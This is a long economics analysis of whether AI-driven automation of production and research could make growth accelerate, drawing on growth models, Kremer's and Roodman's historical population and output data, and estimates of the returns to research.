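The table sets β at 3.1, which follows from the US estimate of returns to research that Erdil and Besiroglu use. Capital's exponent in research is assumed to be 0.1 today and 1 when machines do all the research. Automating production raises α to 0.95 and leaves 5 percent for land. The last column shows the result of a 1 percent improvement in technology after one pass through the loop, from technology to machines and back.

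| Case | α | Capital's exponent in research | α + λ/β | Further improvement after one round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.43 | 0.05% |
| Research automated | 0.4 | 1 | 0.72 | 0.54% |
| Production automated | 0.95 | 0.1 | 0.98 | 0.65% |
| Both automated | 0.95 | 1 | 1.27 | 6.5% |

In the last row, 1 percent better technology supports 20 percent more machines, and 20 percent more research raises technology by a further 6.5 percent. In the note, Jones calls the ratio of the second improvement to the first, here 6.5, the loop gain. When it is below one, each round adds less than the one before and the effect dies out.

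Automating production raises the sum from 0.43 to 0.98, most of the way to 1, the threshold above which growth accelerates. Partly automating research is then enough to pass the threshold, because capital's exponent in research needs to rise only from 0.1 to just above 0.155. If research were automated first, the sum would reach 0.72, and automating production would then raise it above 1.

The value of 0.98 is so close to one that the result depends on the assumed land share. If land's share were 3 percent instead of 5, automating production would be enough without any change in research. With no fixed factor, α would be 1 and growth would be hyperbolic for any positive exponent on capital in research, however quickly ideas got harder to find.

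An economy just below the line can also grow very fast. Suppose production is automated, research is not, and the number of researchers grows by 1 percent a year. On a steady path output grows 20 times as fast as technology, and so do the machines that researchers use. If g is the growth rate of technology, then

3.1 g = 0.1 × 20 g + 0.9 × 1%

which makes g about 0.8 percent and output growth about 16 percent a year. This is several times today's rate, although the growth is exponential.

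When both are automated, c is 1.17, so growth accelerates slightly more slowly than on the hyperbolic path in the earlier table of growth patterns, where c is 1.2.

The rows where machines do only part of the research assume an elasticity of substitution of one between machines and people. Aghion and colleagues show that if research tasks are complements, human researchers eventually limit progress no matter how many machines there are. In that case, automating a few more tasks raises the level of technology but not its long-run growth rate. Only full automation, or automation that keeps advancing, removes the limit.

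### Research automated alone

The table may be too generous to an economy that automates only research. It assumes that production keeps an elasticity of substitution of one, so that extra machines always remain useful to the same number of workers. Trammell and Korinek assume that machines and workers are complements. Labour then limits production, and output is roughly proportional to technology times the number of workers:

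Y ∝ A L

With a constant workforce, machines grow only as fast as technology. Research effort is proportional to A, and

growth rate of A ∝ A^(λ−β)

Growth is hyperbolic only if the returns to research, λ/β, exceed one. With the production function in the table, returns of 0.6 would be enough. With λ at 1 and β at 3.1, returns are 0.32, well below both thresholds.

The same inequality determines whether AI that improves its own software can accelerate without more hardware. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) covers this case, where A is the efficiency of AI software. The number of AI researchers is the available computing power multiplied by A, so doubling efficiency doubles the number of researchers. If computing power is fixed, A rises each year by an amount proportional to A^(1+λ−β), and the exponent is above one only when λ is greater than β.

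If λ is below β, automating research still raises the long-run growth rate of a growing economy. In Trammell and Korinek's model, technology grows at λ/β times the growth rate of the workforce before automation and λ/(β−λ) times that rate afterwards. If the workforce grows by 1 percent a year, automation raises technology growth from 0.32 to 0.48 percent a year.

The temporary effect could be much larger, because very little of the economy's capital now does research. Using Carlsmith's estimate of the brain's computing power, Trammell and Korinek calculate that the Nvidia chips in existence in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers, roughly as many researchers as the world employs, if AI software were as efficient as a brain. The stock of chips had been doubling about every ten months, and investors had a lot of room to expand it further because spending on information-processing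 equipment was still less than 2 percent of US output.

Suppose technology has been improving by 1 percent a year, and research effort suddenly rises a hundredfold and stays there. If λ is 1, the rate of improvement jumps to 100 percent a year, measured continuously. It slows to 24 percent after one year, 6 percent after five and 3 percent after ten, by which time technology has tripled. Such a sudden rise in research effort is unrealistic, and λ may be below 1, but the example shows how research alone could produce about a year of explosive growth, and several more years of unusually fast growth, without meeting the condition for hyperbolic growth.

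Research may also need information that computers cannot supply. Trammell and Korinek suggest that much technological progress comes from learning by doing, through factories, products and customers. If research needs this information, millions of virtual scientists would eventually have to wait for the rest of the economy to generate it.

An economy that automates only research might soon automate production too, because a burst of research could produce the robots and software needed to do it. The economy would then move from the second row of the table to the fourth.

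### Several technologies that improve one another

Describing technology with a single level hides large differences between fields. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin et al., 2026) models a network in which progress in one field makes research in others more productive. In this model, growth becomes explosive when two feedback loops together overcome diminishing returns. The first is this spillover between fields. In the second, better technology raises output, which pays for more research.

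A version with three technologies shows how such a condition works. Let S be the amount of AI work that software gets out of a given amount of computing, H the computing power that chips provide per dollar, and A general technology, which raises the output of the whole economy. The total amount of AI research effort, E, is the money invested in machines multiplied by the other two:

E = K × H × S

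Each field has its own λ and β. Let r be its returns to research, λ/β, and let f be its automated share, the fraction of research tasks that AI does. People do the rest, and their number is fixed. If the elasticity of substitution between tasks is one, a 1 percent rise in E raises research effort in a field by f percent and eventually raises its technology by f × r percent. On a path of steady growth, therefore,

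growth of S = f_S r_S × growth of E

growth of H = f_H r_H × growth of E

growth of A = f_A r_A × growth of E

Research effort grows at the sum of the growth rates of K, H and S. Capital grows at 1/(1−α) times the growth rate of A, as before. Adding these up and dividing by the growth of E gives the borderline case, and growth is hyperbolic when the left-hand side is larger:

f_S r_S + f_H r_H + f_A r_A/(1−α) > 1

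Each term measures how much further research effort a field generates from an initial 1 percent increase. Better software lets every chip do more research, so the software term is the automated share times the returns. The chip term has the same form because better chips provide more computing for the same money. General research affects AI only through output. Its term is divided by 1−α because higher output also builds up the stock of machines, which raises output again. If general research is the only automated field and is fully automated, the condition reduces to the single-technology condition, r_A/(1−α) > 1.

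This version leaves out the direct effect of better software and chips on output when AI also works in production. If a is the part of α that belongs to AI workers, including this effect multiplies the software and chip terms by 1 + a/(1−α). For instance, if AI took over a third of labour's present exponent of 0.6, a would be 0.2, α would rise from 0.4 to 0.6, and both terms would be 50% larger.

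Fields can accelerate together even if none could alone. Suppose returns are 0.6 in both software and chips, and AI does all the research in both. If only software improved, 1 percent more research effort would improve software by 0.6 percent, then by another 0.36 percent, and so on in shrinking steps. If chips improve too, the same 1 percent improves both software and chips by 0.6 percent. Research effort then rises by 1.2 percent, so the next round of improvements is larger. Ideas get harder to find in each field as before, but each field also benefits from discoveries in the other, so its research effort grows faster than the difficulty. Fully automated general research, with returns of 0.32 and α at 0.4, would add another 0.53 to the sum of 1.2.

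Fields with high returns also matter more than their size suggests. Davidson and colleagues run a simulation based on trends in AI progress in which all of software research is automated but only 5 percent of tasks in other sectors are. Simulated output still reaches infinity within six years. They find that bottlenecks do not overturn this result if the remaining tasks are automated fast enough.

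### The knife-edge objection

Samuel Hammond argues in the Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023) that forecasts of explosive growth are "a trivial consequence of these knife-edge dynamics". If only capital accumulates, sustained growth requires α to be exactly one. If α is slightly lower, diminishing returns eventually stop growth, and if it is slightly higher, growth accelerates without limit. In his view, economists who assume that AI makes all inputs accumulable are therefore assuming the explosive growth they forecast.

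The criticism applies to models with fixed technology. Once machines also do research, the threshold for α is 1 − λ/β, which is 0.68 when λ/β is 0.32. Any α between 0.68 and 1 leads to hyperbolic growth, even though production has diminishing returns. If AI could do all human work, replication would put α at one minus the share of fixed factors. Land and other fixed factors would then need a share of 32 percent, more than six times the 5 percent assumed here, to bring α down to the threshold. With a constant population, exponential growth is the knife-edge case, because it requires α + λ/β to equal exactly one.

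Hammond knows the 0.68 figure but doubts the research estimate behind it. Research productivity has fallen steeply, and he expects the returns to research to drift towards zero unless there is a major technological breakthrough. The calculation already includes the fall so far, which is why β is 3.1 rather than zero. A further fall would change the result only if it were large. With λ at 1, the sum stays above one as long as β is below 1/(1−α), which is 5 when α is 0.8, 10 when α is 0.9, and 20 when α is 0.95. At a β of 20, doubling technology would make the next 1 percent improvement about a million times harder to find.

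Whether β would rise that far depends on why ideas get harder to find. Aghion and colleagues distinguish two reasons. One is that each generation of researchers has more to learn before it can contribute, which AI might overcome because it can absorb much more knowledge than a person. The other is that people make the easy discoveries first, and AI would face the same shortage. If the number of possible technologies is finite, β must eventually rise without limit, as Trammell and Korinek note, but that does not show that we are close to running out of technologies to discover.

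Hammond also compares AI workers to migrant labourers in Qatar, who are so numerous that one more adds little. This happens when the number of workers grows while other inputs stay fixed. In the models here, the economy also builds equipment for its new workers, so their productivity falls only to the extent that land or some other fixed factor runs short.

His argument about aggregation is stronger. A pizzeria may have increasing returns, but people get tired of pizza and switch to hamburgers, and ideas for making pizza may not help with hamburgers. If the number of products grows with the economy, research has to spread over more of them, so a larger research effort does not necessarily make technology as a whole improve faster. Some growth models use this mechanism to explain why growth has stayed steady while the number of researchers has risen, without assuming that ideas get harder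 to find.

If those models are right, automating research does not produce hyperbolic growth, but automating production still raises growth a great deal. With technology improving by a steady 1 percent a year and α at 0.95, output eventually grows by 1 percent divided by 0.05, or 20 percent a year. Without a fixed factor, growth is double-exponential. Hammond's aggregation argument weakens the case for infinite output at a finite date much more than the case for fast growth.

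The equation is also an assumption. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* gives examples of feedback that is slightly stronger than proportional but weaker than any power above one. If A rises each year by A × log A, for instance, growth is only double-exponential. Delays matter more, because training a model or building a chip factory takes months or years, and its benefits cannot feed into the next round until it is finished. If each round takes at least some minimum time, only finitely many rounds can happen before any given date, so output cannot reach infinity by then, however large α + λ/β is.

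Delays in the feedback change the end of the growth path more than its beginning. Suppose an economy follows the hyperbolic equation with c = 1.2 and starts at 30 percent growth. With continuous feedback, output reaches infinity in year 17. If the feedback takes effect only once a year, output in year 17 is about 1,900 times its initial level, and its growth rate is 135 percent a year and still rising.

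### Whether fast innovation can pay for itself

Accelerating growth might be technically possible without anyone having a reason to pay for it. In Schumpeterian models, a firm invents a better product and earns monopoly profits until a rival invents a better one. The faster innovation becomes, the less time each firm has to recover its costs. Trammell and Korinek point out that in many of these models capital is already the only input to research, yet growth is steady because the prospect of profit, rather than a shortage of researchers, limits innovation.

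Faster improvement greatly reduces what a single innovator earns. Suppose each innovation improves a product by 10 percent and brings its owner profits equal to 10 percent of sales. If the product improves by 2 percent a year, an innovation stays ahead for about five years and earns roughly half a year's sales. If the product improves by 30 percent a year, the innovation stays ahead for less than four months and earns about 3 percent of a year's sales. To be worth making, it can then cost only about one-fifteenth as much relative to the size of the market.

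However, the industry's total profits do not shrink, because some firm always owns the best version and earns the 10 percent. Faster innovation divides the same profits among more innovators. Research can keep a constant share of output, as assumed in the derivation, if innovations become cheap enough relative to the market.

Reinvestment accelerates growth if α + λ/β > 1. When λ is 1, the cost of improving technology by a given percentage is proportional to A^β, where A is the level of technology. If β is 3.1, a 10 percent improvement makes the next one 34 percent more expensive. In today's economy, with a constant population, a 10 percent improvement eventually raises output by only 17 percent, so innovation becomes more expensive relative to the market. If production and research are both automated, it raises output almost sevenfold, and the relative cost falls steeply. In Schumpeterian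 models where capital is the only research input, steady growth requires the cost of innovation to rise as fast as the market, but here it would rise more slowly.

Profits could still disappear through imitation. Aghion and colleagues suggest that AI may make it easier to take products apart and copy them. Imitators, unlike rival inventors, would reduce the industry's total profits. Firms might respond by keeping inventions secret instead of patenting them, and governments could pay for research directly. But a market that relied on monopoly profits to fund research would underinvest in it.

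An appendix to the same work presents a model in which AI ends growth. Innovation in the model has two stages. First a new general technology arrives, and AI can speed up this stage without limit. Then human researchers have to design a product that uses the technology. Aghion and colleagues conclude that as the first stage becomes instantaneous, the reward for human research falls to zero, so people stop doing it and growth stops.

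The equations in the appendix do not support this conclusion. An innovator loses its monopoly only when people complete the human stage of the next innovation. If nobody did that work, the last innovator would keep its monopoly for ever, which would make the next innovation very profitable. As the first stage becomes instantaneous, the equation for the reward to research becomes the same as in the ordinary Schumpeterian model at the start of the appendix, where people keep doing research and growth is steady. The human stage therefore limits how fast the economy can grow but does not stop growth.

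Aghion and colleagues add that, even on the original reading, growth could become explosive again if AI also did the second stage. They note that if speeding up the first stage costs money, nobody would pay to speed it up without limit once people had stopped doing the second.

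## The historical record from when population rose with output

The condition for accelerating growth, α + λ/β > 1, describes a machine economy that nobody has built, but there is one historical case to compare it with. For most of the past 10,000 years, more output fed more people, who then did more work and had more ideas. Labour was an accumulable input, as it would be again if output could buy AI workers. Economists have studied whether growth accelerated during that time and, if so, whether this feedback caused it.

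### How more food led to more ideas

The theory that population grows until food runs short goes back to Thomas Malthus. Ashraf and Galor (2011) write in *Dynamics and Stagnation in the Malthusian Epoch* that better technology in the pre-industrial era raised income per person only temporarily, and eventually produced a population that was larger but not much richer. Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, combined this theory with Romer's point that ideas are nonrival. If everyone has the same chance of inventing something, a population twice as large makes twice as many inventions, which all its members can use.

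Kremer's production function is

Y = A L^α T^(1−α)

where T is land, which is fixed. The accumulable input is people instead of machines, so α is now the exponent on labour. Kremer suggests a value of about two thirds, which leaves one third for land. When income per person rises above the level that keeps the population stable, the population grows and each person has less land to work with, until income falls back. In the simplest version this happens immediately. Y/L is then constant, which gives

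L ∝ A^(1/(1−α))

so a 1 percent improvement in technology supports 3 percent more people. Kremer also assumes that the growth rate of technology is proportional to the number of people. Since population grows at a fixed multiple of that rate,

growth rate of L = b L

where b is a constant. This is hyperbolic growth with c equal to 2: a population twice as large grows twice as fast.

To allow for ideas getting harder to find, Kremer uses the research equation of the semi-endogenous model, with the whole population as the research effort. The result is

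growth rate of L ∝ L^(λ − β(1−α))

Population growth accelerates if the exponent is positive, which again means α + λ/β > 1. The condition is the same for people as for machines because in both cases more output leads to more workers.

### A million years of population growth

Kremer tested the model on estimates of world population from one million BC to 1990. The figures before 10,000 BC come from Edward Deevey, those up to 1900 from Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones's *Atlas of World Population History*, and most later ones from the United Nations. Kremer compared the population growth rate in each of 37 periods with the population at its start. Annual growth was 0.524 percentage points higher for each additional billion people, and the fitted line passed almost exactly through the origin, as the simple model predicts. Population size accounted for 92 percent of the variation in growth rates.

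The last column of the table multiplies each population by this slope.

| Start of period | Population | Annual growth in Kremer's data | Growth predicted by the slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 BC | 4 million | 0.0045% | 0.002% |
| 1000 BC | 50 million | 0.14% | 0.03% |
| AD 1 | 170 million | 0.06% | 0.09% |
| 1700 | 610 million | 0.33% | 0.32% |
| 1900 | 1.6 billion | 0.83% | 0.85% |
| 1960 | 3.0 billion | 2.0% | 1.6% |
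| 1980 | 4.5 billion | 1.8% | 2.3% |

The line fits the last few centuries well but antiquity badly. Population growth after 1000 BC was about five times what the slope predicts, and faster than after AD 1, when the population was more than three times as large. The 92 percent figure depends heavily on recent periods, when growth was much faster. When Kremer gave more weight to long periods, in which fluctuations average out, the slope hardly changed but the share of variation explained fell to 62 percent. Three other sets of population estimates gave slopes between 0.50 and 0.82.

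The slope implies that the population, starting from its 1960 level, would become infinite in about 2023. In 1960 the cyberneticist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a similar curve and announced, apparently as a joke, that the population would become infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026. Population growth has instead slowed since the late 1960s.

Growth since the Second World War is evidence against the idea that technology sped up by itself and population merely followed. Kremer calculated that, for this idea to match the population data, a doubling of technology would have to make technology grow eight times as fast. Technology roughly doubled in the decades after the war, but its growth rate did not rise by anything close to eightfold.

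### Land masses that lost contact

Around 10,000 BC, as the ice age ended, rising seas separated the Old World, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and the small Flinders Island. If they all began with similar technology and population density, the larger ones had more people and should have progressed faster.

By 1500, the larger regions had more advanced technology. The Old World was the most advanced, followed by the Americas, which had cities and agriculture. Mainland Australians were hunter-gatherers, and Tasmanians lacked the mainland's boomerangs and spear-throwers. The people of Flinders Island, which covers about 680 square kilometres, had died out. If size had no effect on technology, the four regions still inhabited would fall into this order by chance one time in 24, or one time in 120 with Flinders Island included.

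Kremer also chose the value of b that makes the model match the Old World's population density, then used it to predict the density of each region.

| Region | Land area (million km²) | People per km² in 1500 | Predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84 | 4.85 | 4.85 (fitted) |
| Americas | 38 | 0.36 | 0.056 |
| Australia | 7.7 | 0.026 | 0.034 |
| Tasmania | 0.07 | 0.018–0.074 | 0.031 |

The model correctly predicts almost no growth in Australia and Tasmania, but its figure for the Americas is six times too low. It also needs a value of b about six times as large as the one from the world population data. Kremer attributes this difference partly to technology spreading between regions. The ranking of the regions is better evidence, because it would be hard to explain if technology improved at a pace unrelated to population. But it covers only five cases, and a larger land mass also has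 more kinds of plants and animals to domesticate, which could produce the same order.

### World output since 10,000 BC

Roodman (2020), in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, fitted a hyperbolic model to world output instead of population, using estimates from 10,000 BC to 2019. In the model, the growth rate depends on the level of output, so random shocks to output have lasting effects. A plague that reduces output, for example, also slows later growth. The shocks make the timing of a take-off very uncertain. Of twenty histories that Roodman simulated from the same starting point, one took off by 3000 BC and others had not done so by AD 5000. Actual output mostly stayed between the 40th and 60th percentiles of 10,000 simulated paths.

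In simulations that start from output in 2019, the median year in which output reaches infinity is 2047, with a 95 percent range of 16 years either way. The simulations extend a historical pattern that had already changed by 2019. On the smooth curve that leads to 2047, output would have been growing by more than 6 percent a year in 2019, but it had only doubled since 2000, an average of less than 4 percent a year.

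Roodman tested the model by fitting it to data up to a given date and then predicting the next figure. With data up to 1700, output in 1820 was higher than on about 95 percent of the simulated paths. The figures for 1870 and 1913 were also above the 90th percentile, even though the data used to fit the model by then included the earlier acceleration. All four figures since 1990 were unusually low compared with the predictions. The model therefore misses both the size of the nineteenth-century take-off and the steadiness of recent growth. Its fit to past data also does not establish what will happen next. When Roodman added natural resources that the economy uses up to a related simulation, the take-off turned into a collapse.

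### How falling birth rates broke the loop

Kremer's full model limits how fast people can multiply. As technological progress speeds up, population growth eventually falls behind and income per person rises. Higher income speeds up population growth among poor people but leads richer people to have smaller families. Once income passes the turning point, population growth slows while technology continues to improve. The model therefore predicts that the acceleration will end even without famine or exhausted resources. World population growth peaked at 2.1 percent in 1968 and, according to Roodman, had halved by 2020.

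This change in family size is known as the demographic transition, which Davidson dates to about 1880 in developed countries. From then on, extra output made people richer rather than more numerous, and within a few decades growth in the leading economies stopped accelerating.

Ideas may also have become harder to find in the twentieth century, which could have ended the acceleration without any change in birth rates. Davidson examined this with several growth models and concluded that the demographic transition mattered more. If population had kept responding to output, growth would have kept accelerating despite falling research productivity. Without that response, acceleration would have ended even if research had stayed much more productive. The values used earlier are consistent with this conclusion, since α + λ/β is 1.27 when output can increase both machines and labour, and only 0.43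 in today's economy.

Davidson argues that AI could restore the loop, with more ideas leading to more output, then more AI systems, and then more ideas. Growth accelerated when labour last rose with output, so by default Davidson expects it to accelerate again if AI restores the loop. The strength of this historical argument depends on how strong the evidence is that the loop caused the earlier acceleration.

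### How much of the ancient data is guesswork

Garfinkel (2020), in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, found very little support for a long hyperbolic trend. Kremer's population figures from 10,000 BC to 400 BC appear to come from a single speculative paragraph in an older book. Guinnane, in *We Do Not Know the Population of Every Country in the World*, describes the *Atlas* figures before 1500 as "little more than guesses" for most countries.

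Estimates of output do not provide an independent check on the population figures. What We Owe the Future's *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023) explains that Brad De Long's long-run series of world output uses Kremer's population figures, and that Angus Maddison's estimates before 1500 draw heavily on the *Atlas*. Roodman's first data point is 4 million people multiplied by a subsistence income of $400 a year.

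Kremer argued that errors in the data should hide the pattern rather than create it. If an estimate for one date is too low, growth from that date looks too fast, so small populations appear to grow quickly, contrary to the prediction. This holds for random errors, but McEvedy and Jones often inferred a population's size from their view of its economy, and they rounded their figures, so their errors may not be random.

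Whether population growth accelerated after AD 1 depends on the estimate of population in that year. Kremer's main data put it at 170 million, with growth of 0.04 percent a year from 10,000 BC to AD 1 and 0.06 percent from then until 1500. John Durand's estimates, one of the sets Kremer used as a check, have midpoints of 300 million in AD 1 and 510 million in 1500. Growth after AD 1 is then about 0.035 percent a year, slightly slower than before it if the figure of 4 million for 10,000 BC is right.

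The AI researcher Paul Christiano, replying to Garfinkel, accepted that the figures for this period are probably too poor to use. He thought this removed one piece of evidence for continuous acceleration but left two others: growth was much slower in the very distant past, and it clearly sped up after 1500.

Garfinkel also found that Kremer's model may not produce hyperbolic growth if the returns to research are estimated from modern data. Kremer combined the population record with modern growth rates to obtain λ of 1.2 and β of 0.6, which makes the returns to research 2. This calculation attributes technology growth of 2 percent a year to population growth of 1 percent a year. But the number of researchers has risen much faster than the population, so the same progress took far more research effort and the returns must be lower. If the returns are 0.32, the US value, and α is two thirds,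 their sum is 0.99. This is below 1, so population growth would not have accelerated.

Land may have been an even tighter limit than Kremer assumed. In *When Did Growth Begin?*, Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson (2025) used the Black Death to estimate that a 1 percent fall in population raised English wages by about 0.7 percent. In Kremer's production function, this implies an α of only 0.3, so the returns to research would have to exceed 0.7 for growth to accelerate. If the loop did drive growth in the past, early research was probably more productive than modern research, perhaps because more easy discoveries remained.

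### Smooth acceleration or separate jumps

The growth rate could also have risen in a few steps. Hanson divided economic history into three periods of exponential growth, based on hunting, farming and industry. According to *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*, he found that the economy grew more than a hundred times faster in each period than in the one before.

Garfinkel considers a one-off change around the Industrial Revolution at least as consistent with the evidence as a hyperbolic trend. Growth seems to have had different causes in each period. Farmers converted land, improved crops and accumulated draft animals, which nomadic people could hardly do. Industrial economies have fossil fuels, mass education and organised research. Using population data up to 1700, Garfinkel estimated that the exponent relating the growth rate to population was between −0.2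 and 0.5. An exponent of zero means exponential growth, and Kremer's simple model requires an exponent of 1.

Replying to Garfinkel, Roodman points out that the exponent does not have to be 1, because any value above zero produces hyperbolic growth. Roodman's estimate for world output since 10,000 BC is about 0.55. Garfinkel's range for the years before 1700 includes both zero and values close to Roodman's, so it is consistent with both exponential and hyperbolic growth.

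Christiano objected that three exponentials fit the data after 1500 badly and need more adjustable numbers than one accelerating curve, which makes a good fit less impressive. Garfinkel answered that a transition lasting a few centuries would look like gradual acceleration while it was under way. Potatoes and maize from the Americas also raised the population of the Old World after 1500, which is unlikely to happen again.

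A single process can produce what looks like a jump. Jones (1999), in *Was an Industrial Revolution Inevitable?*, matches thousands of years of nearly constant living standards followed by a dramatic rise with one growth model. *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution* (2024) reproduces the hyperbolic curve with a different process, in which growth comes from combining things that already exist. When this model advances in separate steps instead of continuously, it never reaches infinity.

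Roodman now finds it plausible that growth accelerated in episodes, and his own results for the nineteenth century suggest the same. Even if past accelerations were separate jumps, there could be another. Hanson extrapolated from the earlier jumps and expected very large changes within a century. Smooth acceleration would be a stronger reason to expect faster growth from AI, because it would mean that the feedback from output to workers had operated throughout. If the jumps had separate causes, we can learn from history that large accelerations are possible, but much less about what causes them.

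### Institutions and the escape from land

Many historians explain the Industrial Revolution by institutions rather than population size. One well-known account starts with England's Glorious Revolution of 1688, after which Parliament shared power with the Crown and property became more secure. Bouscasse and colleagues estimate that productivity in England did not grow between 1250 and 1600, then grew 2 percent per decade until 1800 and 5 percent per decade from 1810 to 1860. These estimates do not fit the account's timing, because growth began almost a century before 1688 and did not speed up much in the century after.

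Earlier changes such as the end of feudalism, printing, overseas trade and stronger property rights for farmers remain possible causes. The long period without growth is not strong evidence against Kremer, because his data imply productivity growth of only 0.4 percent per decade from 1200 to 1500, which is too little for the English estimates to rule out.

Institutions and population can both affect growth. Kremer expects differences between countries to depend mostly on institutions, because countries can use each other's inventions. Belgium, for example, is rich even though relatively few inventors live there. These differences might average out across the whole world over thousands of years, leaving the effect of population. But they did not average out over the two or three centuries in which growth rose most, which include the only acceleration that everyone accepts.

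Another explanation of the Industrial Revolution is closer to the economics of AI. *When Did Growth Begin?* attributes much of the faster growth in output to land becoming less important in production. England's population and capital grew very quickly after 1760. If production had still depended on land as much as before, rents should have soared, but they rose only modestly. Land probably became less important because coal replaced sources of energy that came from it, such as firewood and fodder for working animals. Estimated productivity growth after 1810 is 19 percent per decade when the model leaves out capital and the change in land's importance, but 5 percent when it includes both.

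α rose because the share of a fixed factor fell. If land's exponent falls from 0.4 to 0.2, the multiplier 1/(1−α) doubles from 2.5 to 5, so output can grow twice as fast at the same rate of technological improvement.

*Explosive growth from substitution* compares land's role in the past with labour's role now. Land was the input an economy could not produce more of, but steam power let it manage with less. AI might similarly reduce the need for labour, which would raise α much further. Wages could then rise far less than output, as landowners' rents did once the economy needed their land less.

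However, the measurement concerns land and does not show that machines replaced workers. Robert Allen argues that high wages and cheap coal made it profitable to invent labour-saving machines such as the spinning jenny, but these took over particular tasks in an economy whose workforce was growing quickly. The same change is not yet visible for labour, whose share of income has not fallen much in the 2020s. Although the title calls the growth explosive, it was far below 30 percent a year. The Industrial Revolution shows that growth can rise when an economy becomes less dependent on a fixed factor, but it does not show how completely AI can remove the need for people.

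### When machines are the added workers

Output could feed back into growth much faster through machines than it did through population. Bouscasse and colleagues estimate that doubling incomes in pre-industrial England raised population growth by only 3 to 6 percentage points per decade, and that after a plague the population took more than a century to recover half its losses. Even at its peak growth rate of 2.1 percent a year, the world's population would have needed 33 years to double. Binder estimates that a fully automated economy that reinvests everything would double in 1.2 years. Machines also have no equivalent of the demographic transition, because their owners can keep building more of them as incomes rise, provided that this is profitable.

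Fixed factors such as land should limit growth less in a fully automated economy than they did in a farming one. If land's exponent is 0.05, growth accelerates when returns to research exceed 0.05. The threshold is a third in Kremer's version and 0.7 with the estimate from the Black Death. Research has probably become less productive since the farming era, but the lower threshold makes that decline less important. The case for acceleration under full automation therefore does not depend on Kremer being right about the ancient world.

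The historical record is a weaker guide to whether people would want the extra output. Population rose about 150-fold between 10,000 BC and 1700 in Kremer's data, and most people still lived close to subsistence. Output could grow that much because each additional worker was also another person to feed, which would not be true of AI workers. The record also cannot show that machines will be able to do everything people do. Each new generation could learn all the existing jobs, and some became inventors, without anyone having to design that ability.

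All growth in the historical record is also far slower than the growth that AI might cause. Davidson notes that world growth took thousands of years to rise from 0.03 to 0.3 percent a year, and then only a few hundred years to reach 3 percent. Both higher rates were unprecedented when they occurred, so the lack of precedent is a weak objection to growth of 30 percent a year. But two tenfold increases are weak evidence of a pattern, especially since the first depends on the disputed ancient data and the growth rate has not risen in a sustained way since about 1900.

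## Estimates of the returns to research

Whether reinvestment accelerates growth depends on the returns to research, λ/β. Economists estimate this ratio from historical data, and their estimates differ greatly between fields. A lasting 1 percent rise in research effort eventually raises the level of technology by about 0.3 percent in the US economy as a whole, roughly 1 percent in AI software, and about 5 percent in computer chips.

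### Comparing two growth rates

An estimate needs two records: how fast a technology improved, and how fast research effort on it grew. On the steady path of the semi-endogenous growth model, the two rates give the returns directly:

λ/β = (growth rate of A) / (growth rate of R)

If a crop's yield rises by 2 percent a year while the number of plant breeders rises by 6 percent a year, the returns to research are one third. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) derive the same ratio of growth rates for AI research and point out that it is exact only while progress is steady.

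Neither growth rate is easy to measure. Economists measure technology by productivity or by performance, such as the number of transistors on a chip. They often measure research effort by dividing research spending by the wages of skilled workers, which gives the number of researchers the money could hire. Research spending also pays for equipment, so this measure covers more than people.

### The US economy and computer chips

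The standard estimates come from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones, Van Reenen and Webb, 2020). For the US economy, the paper measures technology (A in the production function) by total factor productivity, the part of output that capital and labour do not account for. It measures research effort by spending on research and other intellectual property, divided by the average earnings of highly educated workers. Between the 1930s and the 2000s, research effort rose 23-fold, or 4.3 percent a year, while productivity growth fell by nearly half. Growth per unit of research effort therefore fell 41-fold, or 5.1 percent a year.

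Productivity grew by about 1.65 percent a year on average. If λ is 1, then β is 5.1/1.65, or 3.1, and the returns to research are 0.32. The simple ratio of growth rates is 1.65/4.3, or 0.38, which is slightly too high because it does not account for the slowdown. The choice of λ makes little difference to the returns. If λ is 0.5, β is 1.8 and the returns are 0.28.

For chips, Bloom and colleagues measured progress by Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, which is growth of 35 percent a year. For research effort, they added up the research spending of chip makers and their equipment suppliers, using patents to estimate how much of each firm's research concerned semiconductors. This effort grew by 6.8 percent a year from 1971 to 2014, so the returns to research are 35/6.8, or about 5.

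Bloom and colleagues are better known for stating the same result more pessimistically, as the finding that doubling the number of transistors on a chip took 18 times as many researchers in 2014 as in the early 1970s. Over the same period, though, the number of transistors on a chip rose more than a millionfold, so ideas for better chips got harder to find only very slowly relative to the size of the improvement. By the same measure, ideas got harder to find much faster in farming. The main estimates for corn, soybeans, cotton and wheat put β between 2.5 and 7.2, so returns were between 0.14 and 0.4.

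The estimate of 5 is less certain than the data behind it, because it is based on transistors per chip, whereas an economy that runs AI researchers on chips benefits from computing power per dollar. Bloom and colleagues also measured the semiconductor industry's productivity, which gives a β of 0.4 and halves the returns to 2.5. The data end in 2014, when Moore's law was already becoming hard to sustain. AI chips have since come to provide much more computing power per dollar, but the industry also spends more on research, so returns may no longer be as high.

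### Why average researchers may have become less able

The US estimate treats every researcher as equally productive, which Ekerdt and Wu (2024) question in *Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research*. The share of the labour force in research has risen a lot. If the people best suited to research chose it first, each expansion brings in people who are somewhat less suited to it, so average ability and output per researcher fall even if ideas have not become harder to find.

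Ekerdt and Wu built a semi-endogenous growth model in which workers choose between research and other jobs, and fitted it to data on earnings in both. They found that the average ability of researchers had fallen substantially. Correcting for this decline raises the estimated returns to research from about one third to about three fifths, which implies that effective research effort grew only about half as fast as the usual measure suggests.

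Ekerdt and Wu call this part of the decline transitory, because the dilution ends once research stops taking a larger share of the workforce. If the population grows by 1 percent a year, technology would then improve by 0.6 percent a year in the long run, rather than 0.32 percent.

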